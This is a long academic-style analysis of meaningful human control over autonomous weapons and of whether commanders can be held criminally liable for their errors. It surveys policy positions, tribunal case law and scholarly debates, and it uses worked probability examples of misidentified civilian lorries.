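Article 36 (2016) described the practical requirements in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper for the last of the informal meetings. It started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening, does not really have control.

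The group concluded that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand. The commander needs accurate information about the aim of the attack, the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, the force it will apply, and the civilians nearby, and must decide while that information is still fresh. If the weapon will operate for a long time, someone may need to be able to stop it. A system of accountability must cover the people who produce and maintain the technology as well as the commander.

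Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Article 36 reasoned that, in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer operation makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces control. But a wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

A drone that mistakes one civilian car in fifty for an army truck has about an 87% chance of striking at least one civilian car on a road with 100 of them. If the commander lets the same drone, running the same software, operate only for an hour at night, when five civilian cars pass, the chance falls to about 10%.

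Article 36 also had a legal reason for insisting on individual attacks. The rules on proportionality and precautions require people to judge each attack, but the treaties do not fix how large an attack can be. If an army could treat a week of drone flights over a province as one attack, a single approval would cover every strike that week. The group feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the concept of an attack in this way until human judgement meant nothing.

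It did not say how small the area must be or how much information is enough. It presented the phrase as a way to organise the debate, and pointed out that "appropriate" or "sufficient" control would leave the same question open. But nobody can judge a commander's conduct by a standard without a threshold. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, published in 2025, still described the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

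### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They treated an autonomous weapon as part of such a process and derived two necessary conditions for control.

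They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drone that had learned to recognise army trucks by their mud would fail in the same way when a farmer's muddy lorry drove past. To meet the condition, a system must get the right answer for the right reason, so that it would still be right if the circumstances changed.

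The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who cannot recall a drone in flight may be responsible because he knew its limits when he launched it.

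Tracing thus makes an answerable person part of the definition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army could fail this condition even though everyone meant well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires, and adding another supervisor would help only if that supervisor had both.

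Under their theory, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be used unlawfully. They would say this of a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and the culprit is then easy to identify. Cases are harder when tracing leads back to inadequate training or an unread manual. The person responsible may deserve moral blame, but for negligence rather than for a war crime.

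### Miller's definition

In *Command Responsibility: A Model for Defining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes taking the missing threshold from military law. He points out that commanders have never controlled every pull of a trigger, and that the law holds them responsible because of their broader control over an operation. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command.

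A commander must therefore be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, explain them to her forces, and restrict at least when and where it operates. If the weapon does something unexpected, the army must be able to find out why, which Miller thinks will require AI whose decisions people can examine.

Miller's example is an autonomous weapon for destroying tanks that is slightly worse than a human at telling tanks from civilian vehicles. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and put up roadblocks. Nearer the towns, she might also have to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas where it may not fire. If that was still not safe enough, a person would have to supervise the weapon, and the commander would need to decide in advance what it should do if the enemy jammed the link.

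This definition is useful because the degree of control varies with the danger and officers already know most of the measures. It explains liability less well. Miller accepts that a commander is not liable for the first unforeseeable failure, but argues that she could become criminally liable if she did not investigate it and kept using the weapon. But command responsibility punishes superiors for ignoring their subordinates' crimes, and by his own account the first failure was probably not a breach of IHL. Her inaction might be dereliction of duty under American military law. The first failure would also warn her about the next launch, but a prosecutor would then be accusing her of her own unlawful attack rather than of failing to control anyone else.

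Miller also assumes that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information. The Yugoslavia tribunal refused to hold commanders criminally liable for neglecting that duty, so his standard is stricter than the tribunal's.

### A human to take the blame

A rule that requires a human controller may produce a controller in name only. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, studied what happens to such people after an accident. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for the accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

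One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer rejected its own readings and silenced the stall warning, which then sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports gave more attention to the pilots' confusion than to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

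In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off in autonomous mode. The local police chief nonetheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

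Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent, and the Uber driver had been looking down. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability. A war crimes court would have to find intent, or at least recklessness, which should protect an operator who had four seconds to understand a screen. But investigators choose whom to investigate before any court considers a suspect's state of mind. If a treaty named the operator as the person in control, they would probably start with the operator. Article 36 had tried to prevent this by requiring information and time to act as well as a human decision. An army that adopted only the human decision would create the scapegoat Elish describes.

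### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had chosen its own wording before the campaign began. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An officer can exercise judgement once, when launching a weapon, whereas control suggests that he can still influence it afterwards. The directive's design rule requires only that the weapon permit human judgement. A separate provision requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

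The 2012 directive contained some of what Article 36 wanted. If a weapon could not finish its attack within a time that matched the commander's intentions, it had to stop or request further instructions. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added a limit on geographic area. Under both versions, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Some supervised systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

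An American official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase about human judgement had not changed and that it was central to the American position at the UN. (In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered another update, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports.)

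In a 2019 statement in Geneva, which Miller quotes, the American delegation complained that the term meaningful human control "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". It thought the important question was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. By that standard, more autonomy could be an improvement if a self-steering missile hits the intended target more often than a gunner would.

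Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of judgement is or who decides. The criticism is fair, though it also applies to "meaningful" human control. The American phrase is easier to satisfy because a state can decide for itself what is appropriate.

### Russia, China, the Red Cross and the treaty campaign

Russia opposed any new treaty. Its delegates argued that existing IHL was sufficient and that the talks lacked an agreed definition of the weapons concerned. In a working paper for the 2019 session, Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. If each state set its own duty of human control, a prosecutor would have very little basis for proving a breach. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators.

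China supported a ban but defined the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and proposed prohibiting only the first group, to leave room for AI development. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would have left most autonomous weapons legal.

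The Red Cross called for new binding rules in 2021. It reasoned that users who cannot foresee a weapon's exact targets cannot easily limit its effects as IHL requires. It also objected on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software determine who dies. It recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. These limits made Article 36's ideas more concrete, since an army could comply with them without first settling what "meaningful" means.

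By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Human Rights Watch survey that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote. Campaigners argued that existing treaties do not expressly require human control. In the 2016 memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic argued that such control would protect human dignity, help armies obey the law and promote accountability. Human Rights Watch later proposed a treaty centered on a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, with negotiations to begin by the end of 2021.

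Negotiations did not begin, but several governments had drafts ready. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists a draft sixth protocol to the CCW from eleven states, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, and separate treaty elements from Chile and Mexico. Eight European states, including France and Germany, took a middle position, proposing to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the others. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed principles and good practices.

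### What the experts could agree on

Because the GGE works by consensus, its reports contain only what all participating governments could accept. At its first session, in 2017, it agreed that states must ensure accountability for lethal action by any weapon their forces use. In 2019 it agreed on eleven Guiding Principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed that November. The principles are not binding and do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

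Two of the principles concern responsibility. One requires humans to remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The other requires states to ensure accountability in accordance with international law, including by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

The second passage resembles the Hague rule on responsible command that Chief Justice Stone relied on in Yamashita's case. It places the weapon inside the chain of command but does not make it anyone's subordinate. Another principle is that states should not anthropomorphise the technology, which suggests they thought of the weapon as equipment. Neither passage on responsibility specifies who in the chain should answer for an unlawful strike, or whether "accountability" means a criminal trial, a reprimand or compensation from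 the state.

According to Digital Watch, the chair's summary of the GGE's 2020 talks listed possible points of agreement, including that human operators and commanders must apply IHL through a chain of responsible command and control, and that a human must exercise judgement over the context in which a weapon operates. The group could not agree on a substantive report, and in 2021 it again failed to reach consensus on its conclusions.

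The short United Nations report for 2022 affirms that a state is internationally responsible for every wrongful act, including acts that involve autonomous weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. Both points were already law, but affirming them made it harder for a government to argue that nobody is responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions. The report's conclusions do not mention human control or say what should happen to a person who breaks the rules. They only list options for the future of the talks, from a binding treaty to no further legal measures.

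In 2023 the experts agreed on more practical measures. According to Digital Watch, their report says that states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, must train operators adequately, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Russia, China and the United States thus accepted several of the measures Article 36 had proposed in 2016, but not its name for them. Since 2024 the group's drafts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The training requirement could also matter in a criminal case, because an officer who has learned how often a weapon fails will find it harder to claim he did not foresee a failure.

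### Whether control and accountability are the same

Article 36 included accountability among the elements of control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, similarly explains that the term is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Under that definition, someone is always responsible when there is control, but an officer could never tell whether he had control by checking his information, the length of the mission and the abort button. It is more useful to define control by such practical features and then ask whether anyone is liable when something goes wrong, since an officer can have control in this sense without anyone being liable.

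Miller gives the example of a commander who verifies a military target, chooses the moment of attack and uses a type of satellite-guided bomb that has proved accurate in tests. The guidance fails and the bomb destroys the house next door. The commander had about as much control over the attack as any commander can have, but she is not guilty of a war crime because she neither intended to hit the house nor had reason to expect it.

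A commander can also be liable without close control of the weapon, because command responsibility depends on control over people. Suppose a drone operator deliberately sends an autonomous drone to attack refugees. His general, on another continent, could not have recalled the drone and learns of the attack only the next morning. If the general has effective control over the operator and neither punishes nor reports him, the general is guilty under the rule in the Čelebići case.

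Control over a weapon is useful to a prosecutor mainly as evidence of the commander's state of mind. If the officer in the earlier example, whose drone mistakes one civilian car in fifty for a truck, received the test results, chose the road and set the hours of operation, he cannot plausibly say that the risk to civilians never occurred to him. But he may still have hoped that the drone would hit only soldiers, in which case his control over the attack proves recklessness at most, and that may not be enough to convict him.

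## Whether commanders are guilty as direct perpetrators, 2014–2025

The most obvious charge against a commander whose autonomous weapon hits civilians is the war crime of attacking civilians. Because he is charged with his own unlawful attack, prosecutors don't have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, but they do have to prove the commander's state of mind. The best-known ruling on whether recklessness is enough comes from the case of Stanislav Galić, who from 1992 to 1994 commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. His troops shelled and sniped at people queuing for bread, collecting water and riding trams.

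### "Wilfully" and "intentionally"

Additional Protocol I punishes those who attack civilians "wilfully". In December 2003 the trial judges in the Galić case at the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the Red Cross's view that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. The appeal judges agreed in 2006. Bo and colleagues cite the same interpretation from the tribunal's judgments against Strugar and the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić.

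The Galić judges also required prosecutors to show that the attacker knew or should have known that the victims were civilians. If the victims' status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that no reasonable person could have taken them for combatants. The judges added that an indiscriminate attack may amount to an attack on civilians.

The tribunal later applied similar reasoning to the choice of a weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered his forces to fire cluster rockets at Zagreb from too far away to aim them at a particular target. The judges took that inaccuracy into account when they found that he had attacked civilians.

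Neither case settled how much risk to civilians makes a commander guilty. The judges found that Galić had ordered the attacks to terrorise the city's inhabitants, so his guilt did not depend on recklessness. Martić's rockets could not hit a chosen target, so his case is very different from one involving a weapon that usually hits the right target.

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians, and the ICC's official list of elements requires the perpetrator to have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Under Article 30, the court's default rule on mental state, the accused must also have been aware of the relevant circumstances, such as the victims' civilian status.

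When the accused did not aim to cause a consequence, Article 30 requires awareness that it "will occur" in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty, so recklessness is not enough. In 2008 the pre-trial judges in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, set a stricter standard for attacks on civilians, requiring direct intent.

Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and some lawyers think that the word "intentionally" in the definition of the crime sets its own standard, which might include *dolus eventualis*. The American law professor Jens David Ohlin has argued against the broader standard, and against the Galić ruling itself. An attacker who bombs a tank factory foresees that workers nearby may die, and the proportionality rule sometimes permits the attack. Ohlin objected that if foreseeing civilian deaths were enough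 to make an attack one "on civilians", the distinction between targeting people and harming them incidentally would disappear.

### Three lorries in a hundred and fifty

In a hypothetical example, a commander has autonomous munitions that search a stretch of road and attack armoured vehicles. He knows from tests that the software mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for armoured vehicles. He expects an enemy armoured column on a road that also carries 150 civilian lorries, and he releases the munitions. One hits a lorry and kills twelve civilians.

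If the software assesses each lorry once and its errors are independent, the expected number of wrong identifications is 150 × 0.02, or three. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^150, about 95%.

The commander did not intend, in the ordinary sense, to attack civilians, since he would have been glad if the munitions had destroyed the column and spared every lorry. He clearly took a risk, because he had the test results. It is harder to decide whether he knew that his munitions would attack civilians, and the answer depends on how many lorries a court considers.

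| Lorries assessed | Expected wrong identifications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 35 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 150 | 3 | 95% |
| 300 | 6 | 99.8% |

The commander made one decision, to release the munitions on that road, and that decision was 95% likely to result in a mistake. The lorry that was hit had only a 2% chance of being misread before the launch, and no court would call that knowledge. But the commander did not decide about each vehicle separately, so the 95% is the relevant figure. Similarly, a man who throws a grenade into a crowd would still face a murder charge even though each person in it had only a small chance of dying.

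Judging each lorry separately would also make the law easy to evade, as would judging each launch separately if the commander could choose the size of the launches. He could divide the mission into ten launches, each covering 15 lorries, and truthfully say that each had only a 26% chance of a mistake. The chance over the whole day would still be 95%. The commander would gain by defining an attack narrowly, whereas Article 36 worried that armies would define it so broadly that one approval covered a week of strikes.

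The mission is the better unit, but over a long enough campaign, some mistake becomes virtually certain for any army, including one that relies on careful human gunners. If that were enough for guilt, every general who fought a long war would be a war criminal, so a high probability of a mistake cannot be the whole test.

The 95% also depends on the errors being independent. If all the lorries were the same model in the same paint, the software might misread either all of them or none. The expected number of errors would still be three, but the chance of at least one would be only 2%. A prosecutor has to prove what the commander believed before the launch. Most people would take a 2% error rate to mean that the weapon is reliable, and the commander may never have calculated the chance of at least one error.

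Even if he had done the calculation, that might not be enough to convict him at the ICC. Knowing that civilians will probably die is different from making them the object of the attack, as Ohlin's point about the factory suggests. The prosecution could answer that the munition selected and struck the civilians' lorry itself, rather than killing them in a strike on a nearby tank. But the software misidentified the lorry as a tank, and the commander had directed it to attack tanks, so on the prevailing reading of the Statute he would probably be acquitted.

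Prosecutors might instead charge him with a disproportionate attack. If the munitions struck every lorry they misread, and each lorry carried twelve people, the expected toll would be 36. They would have to prove he knew that this toll was clearly excessive compared with the value of stopping an armoured column, which may be considerable. Lawyers could also dispute whether harm from deliberate strikes on misidentified targets counts as incidental.

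He is more likely to be convicted under the Galić ruling, because the court would ask whether the risk was justified. It could not decide that from the 2% figure alone. Assume the software recognises 90% of the armour it sees. If the column has 100 vehicles, the software will correctly identify about 90 and misread three lorries as armour, so roughly one target in thirty is civilian. If the column has only three vehicles, it will identify two or three and still misread three lorries. More than half of the targets will be civilian, and the commander's case begins to resemble Martić's. A court would also want to know whether he could have waited for the traffic to thin, closed the road, or had someone check each target.

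### What the commander has to know

The prosecutor in this example has an advantage because the commander had seen the test results. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a similar case in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks turns on a bus full of civilians and the operator does not stop it. The post raises the question of whether it matters if the operator foresaw the risk or never perceived it. Under the Protocol, this matters a great deal because it separates recklessness from negligence.

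Bo and colleagues concluded that whether a commander is guilty as a direct perpetrator depends on how much IHL requires the user of a weapon to know, and lawyers disagree about that. Some think that if a weapon relies on complex software, its user needs technical knowledge of how it reaches its results. The experts they consulted thought it enough to know what effects the weapon will have in the attack at hand. They would judge that knowledge against the weapon's normal and expected use where the commander means to use it. Others doubt that anyone can know all the ways a machine might react to its surroundings.

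No commander can check everything personally, and Bo and colleagues accept that he may assume the people who built and tested the weapon did so in good faith. They see the legal review of new weapons as a way of establishing what he ought to know, because its conclusions can go into the weapon's manual. If the manual told the commander not to use the munitions on roads with heavy civilian traffic, and he used them there anyway, a prosecutor could offer that as evidence of his intent or knowledge. This evidence would be useful but would not prove intent by itself, since an officer can ignore a manual because he is in a hurry.

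A weapon's design might prevent its users from foreseeing its effects, and so from having the necessary knowledge. Bo and colleagues question whether fielding such a weapon is lawful. They mention software that keeps learning after deployment, which some states have said they would never use in autonomous weapons. An officer who launches a weapon with unforeseeable effects may be innocent of the strike, and the more serious fault may lie with those who approved the weapon.

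Marta Bo, that study's lead author and a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, had examined the ICC's version of the crime a year earlier in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She argued that a reading that included recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. The commander on the lorry road fits that description well.

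Yet Bo thought this reading would help only in particular circumstances. She concluded that in most cases where people and machines work together, even the lower standards would not be met, because the machine changes what the person is aware of. Her article dealt with semi-autonomous weapons and AI that helps people choose targets. An officer who sees a lorry labelled "armour" on a screen may simply believe the label. The 2022 study describes the same problem as automation bias, a tendency to trust automated systems too much, and complacency, a failure to monitor them properly. The officer's trust may be foolish, but an officer who sincerely believes he is looking at a tank is not consciously taking a risk with civilians.

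Oddly, this means that someone who approves each target may be harder to convict than a commander who releases a fully autonomous weapon after reading its error rate, because the approver is mistaken about one lorry, while the commander holds a correct belief about 150 lorries.

### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks the argument about accountability gaps is overstated. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians in ways that leave nobody guilty, but denies that this is a reason to prohibit them unless it would happen more often than it does with human soldiers.

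Human soldiers often attack protected people and objects by mistake without committing a war crime. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed one. Nor has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he takes them for Taliban fighters. Heller adds that an honest belief is a defence even if it was grossly negligent, which matches the Rome Statute better than the reasonable-person test in Galić. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. American airmen made this kind of error when they destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

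Technical failures that nobody suspected, such as a malfunction in a reliable cruise missile, also go unpunished. Heller sees no reason to treat an unforeseeable software error differently.

He sees no accountability gap where somebody foresaw the error. In his view, anyone who activates an autonomous weapon is criminally responsible if they intend a war crime, know that one is virtually certain, or are aware that one could result. If the weapon has behaved unpredictably before, its operator can hardly claim ignorance the next time.

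The last category, awareness that a crime could result, is recklessness. Heller says in a footnote that recklessness is sometimes sufficient under customary law, but that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Heller's main text treats the commander on the lorry road, who falls into this category, as guilty, but the ICC would probably acquit him.

Heller also concludes too quickly that programmers can be convicted. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer knew of the flaw but the officer who activated the weapon did not, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But the officer was innocent, so it is unclear what crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice of this kind to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and knowing about a software flaw does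 not establish that purpose.

His comparison with human soldiers is much stronger, but it leaves open whether to count the rate of mistakes or their total. If gunners misread 4% of lorries and the munitions only 2%, the munitions are safer on any given road, making three mistakes where the gunners would make six. But if they are cheap enough for the army to search four such roads instead of one, they will make twelve mistakes, and the number of deaths with nobody to punish will double even though the error rate has halved.

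### Bo's reply

Bo answered in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that the lack of accountability for soldiers' mistakes is real but not inevitable. She attributes it to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are unavoidable. Targeting also involves many people, so the analyst can blame the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander can blame the intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" may hide a failure of the whole system.

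This is a good criticism of armies, but it does not really refute Heller, who asked whether accountability is a reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular. If the fault lies in laws and habits that protect everyone who kills civilians by mistake, reforming them would be more useful than banning one kind of weapon.

Bo makes a stronger objection when she questions whether anyone can make Heller's comparison. There are few reliable statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and states have not agreed what error rate would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate. She asks whether it would be 50% or 70%. A rate measured on a sample of data may also be a poor predictor of how the weapon will perform somewhere new.

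That last problem affects the lorry case. If the testers had shown the software only 100 lorries and it had misread two, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 7%. On the commander's road, that would mean anything from less than one wrong identification to more than ten, before allowing for dust, snow or an unfamiliar model of lorry.

She also objects to separating human errors from machine errors, because a single mistake can involve both people and software. People label the training data and write the target profiles, and the software's output then shapes what other people decide. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that marked people as targets. According to the magazine +972, one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing.

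Bo expects the emphasis in criminal law to move from intent towards knowledge and risk, with courts asking what dangers the user could foresee and understand. She also expects more cases about people who failed to stop an attack. She notes a more basic doubt, raised by the Geneva law professor Paola Gaeta, about whether a strike caused by a system failure is the commander's act at all. Bo's expectations were not based on past prosecutions, since she knew of none for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting.

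Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defended the comparison between machines and soldiers as an empirical question. He cited psychological studies of decisions under stress and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. He agreed that testing cannot reproduce every battlefield for a machine, but argued that training cannot do so for a soldier either, and that a machine can rehearse more situations because it does not need to sleep. He put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He did not return to accountability, so he did not answer Bo's prediction about risk.

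### Honest mistakes and known error rates

Tim McFarland goes further than Heller. In *Accountability* (2020), he rejects the suggestion that autonomy creates a gap that would deprive the law of its force. He tests the claim on a war crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, and also considers civil claims, administrative law and weapons reviews as other ways of holding people to account.

He had sounded more worried in earlier work with Tim McCormack, which Rethinking SLIC quotes. They wrote that accountability for unlawful acts "may not be easily ascribed" to combat personnel or their commanders when a highly autonomous system displaces them from their usual roles. The two positions are compatible if other people, such as developers, are responsible instead. But those people must have the required state of mind, and a developer who honestly disclosed a 2% error rate has not done anything that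 resembles a war crime.

McFarland and Heller are right that autonomy does not create a new gap in the law. An artillery officer who recklessly shells a village while aiming at the battery behind it faces the same uncertainty under Article 30. But autonomy makes more cases depend on recklessness. When a human gunner destroys a lorry by mistake, someone usually believed it was a tank, and that belief is his defence. When an autonomous munition makes the same mistake, nobody held that belief, and there is only a commander who knew that the software would sometimes be wrong.

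As Heller might reply, generals have always known this about their gunners, and nobody prosecutes a general for sending fallible men to war. But a general does not usually have a figure for his gunners' fallibility, and he cannot adjust it. Target-recognition software generally has a threshold, the level of confidence it must reach before it classifies something as a target. If a stricter threshold had cut the error rate on lorries from 2% to 0.5%, while missing more tanks, the expected number of wrong identifications would have fallen from three to 0.75, and the chance of at least one from 95% to about 53%.

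The safeguards Heller proposes in his case for autonomous weapons would make such evidence more likely to exist. He wants people to certify a weapon before battle, when they have time to think, and states to prove that it performs at least as well as soldiers. An army that did both would have test results, and a commander who decided calmly would have no excuse for not reading them. If the commander kept the looser setting to destroy a few more tanks, a court that followed the Galić ruling could well find the risk unjustified. At the ICC, the same results would probably prove only recklessness, which is why some lawyers want to make reckless attacks a separate offence.

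## Command responsibility applied to a machine, element by element, 2016–2026

If a court cannot convict a commander of attacking civilians, a prosecutor might try to convict him as a superior under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The mental element is easier to prove, because Article 28 requires only that a military commander should have known of the crimes, while the charge of attacking civilians requires intent. But a superior is responsible for the crimes of his subordinates, so if no soldier has committed a crime, the prosecutor would have to treat the weapon as the subordinate.

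### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make the fullest argument that command responsibility can cover autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They wrote about software that attacks computer networks, but their reasoning applies equally to munitions. They argue that an autonomous weapon, like a soldier, makes its own decisions within a system of orders, training and supervision. Its relationship with the commander therefore, in their view, "resembles and replicates" a soldier's, except that the commander controls the weapon by technical means.

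The judges at Bemba's trial listed ten signs of effective control, drawn from earlier cases. Buchan and Tsagourias find that most of them apply to an autonomous weapon. A commander can give it orders, change its instructions, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it from the field.

Alessandra Spadaro, a law professor in Utrecht, disagrees in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023). She points out that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon they have. Armies replace and withdraw howitzers, for example, without regarding them as subordinates. Several of the other signs, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people.

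The treaty wording supports Spadaro's position. Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. She adopts a legal commentary's reading of "forces" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute as organised armed forces, groups and units under responsible command, although the word itself looks wide enough to include a machine. She also argues that an officer can delegate authority only to someone who becomes responsible for using it lawfully, and that a machine cannot take on that responsibility.

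Buchan and Tsagourias are right that an autonomous weapon resembles a soldier in one respect, since the commander sets limits for both and does not choose each target. That resemblance alone does not make the commander the weapon's superior in law, because a guard dog also acts on its own within limits and the law does not treat the handler as its superior officer.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) apply command responsibility to decision-support systems such as Lavender, which they call a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure that the software was properly designed and tested, and then monitor it as they would a soldier. Discipline would fall on the people behind the software because, they write, it is not sentient and does not decide autonomously. That concession weakens the label, because if the software decides nothing,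 the decision is made by the officer who approves the target, and he is already a human subordinate.

### Whether there can be a crime without a guilty mind

In Orić's case, the Yugoslavia tribunal required a criminally responsible subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest two ways to meet or avoid that requirement. The first is to treat the machine itself as capable of having the mental element of a crime. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness of a circumstance or consequence, and they argue that a weapon is aware of what it senses and of what will happen when it fires.

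Even if a court accepted this argument, it would not help when the software makes a mistake. A munition that hits a lorry after classifying it as an armoured vehicle would count as aware only of an armoured vehicle, and a soldier with that belief would also be innocent.

They prefer the second way, interpreting "crime" in Article 28 as the wrongful act alone, so that a strike on civilians would be enough, whatever the state of mind behind it. They argue that courts already convict superiors without identifying the individual perpetrators, that a superior must step in before a crime is complete, and that he can be liable even when the killer was not culpable because of mental impairment.

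These arguments are not strong. When unidentified soldiers massacre a village, a court can be sure that somebody meant to kill. A duty to step in early does not make a superior guilty if no crime follows. Spadaro replies that mental impairment is an exceptional excuse for a particular person, whereas no machine can ever form criminal intent.

The proposal would also change the law for human soldiers. A gunner who honestly mistakes a lorry for a tank commits the same outward act as a murderer. If that act alone were enough to establish command responsibility, his general could be convicted of a war crime for negligently failing to prevent an innocent mistake.

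Buchan and Tsagourias support their reading with the theory, favoured by the judges in Halilović's case, that a superior is punished for failing in his own duty. But they acknowledge that Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes. Spadaro would require every element of the underlying crime to be present, including the mental element. On her view, if the weapon's autonomy prevents a human operator from having the necessary state of mind, the operator's superior also escapes liability.

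### Whether an abort button is effective control

Buchan and Tsagourias would judge a commander's control by how the weapon works, and would find it effective if the weapon's programming restricts it to certain targets, places and times, and the commander can monitor it and shut it down. They are less sure when the weapon acts too fast for the commander, sends more data than the commander can use, or is out of contact. One example of lost contact is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The people who released it could no longer reach it because the plant's network was not connected to the internet.

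A weapon that misreads its surroundings is still carrying out its instructions, so its malfunction does not show that the commander has lost control, as a mutiny would. On this account, control ends only if the weapon pursues a goal outside those instructions.

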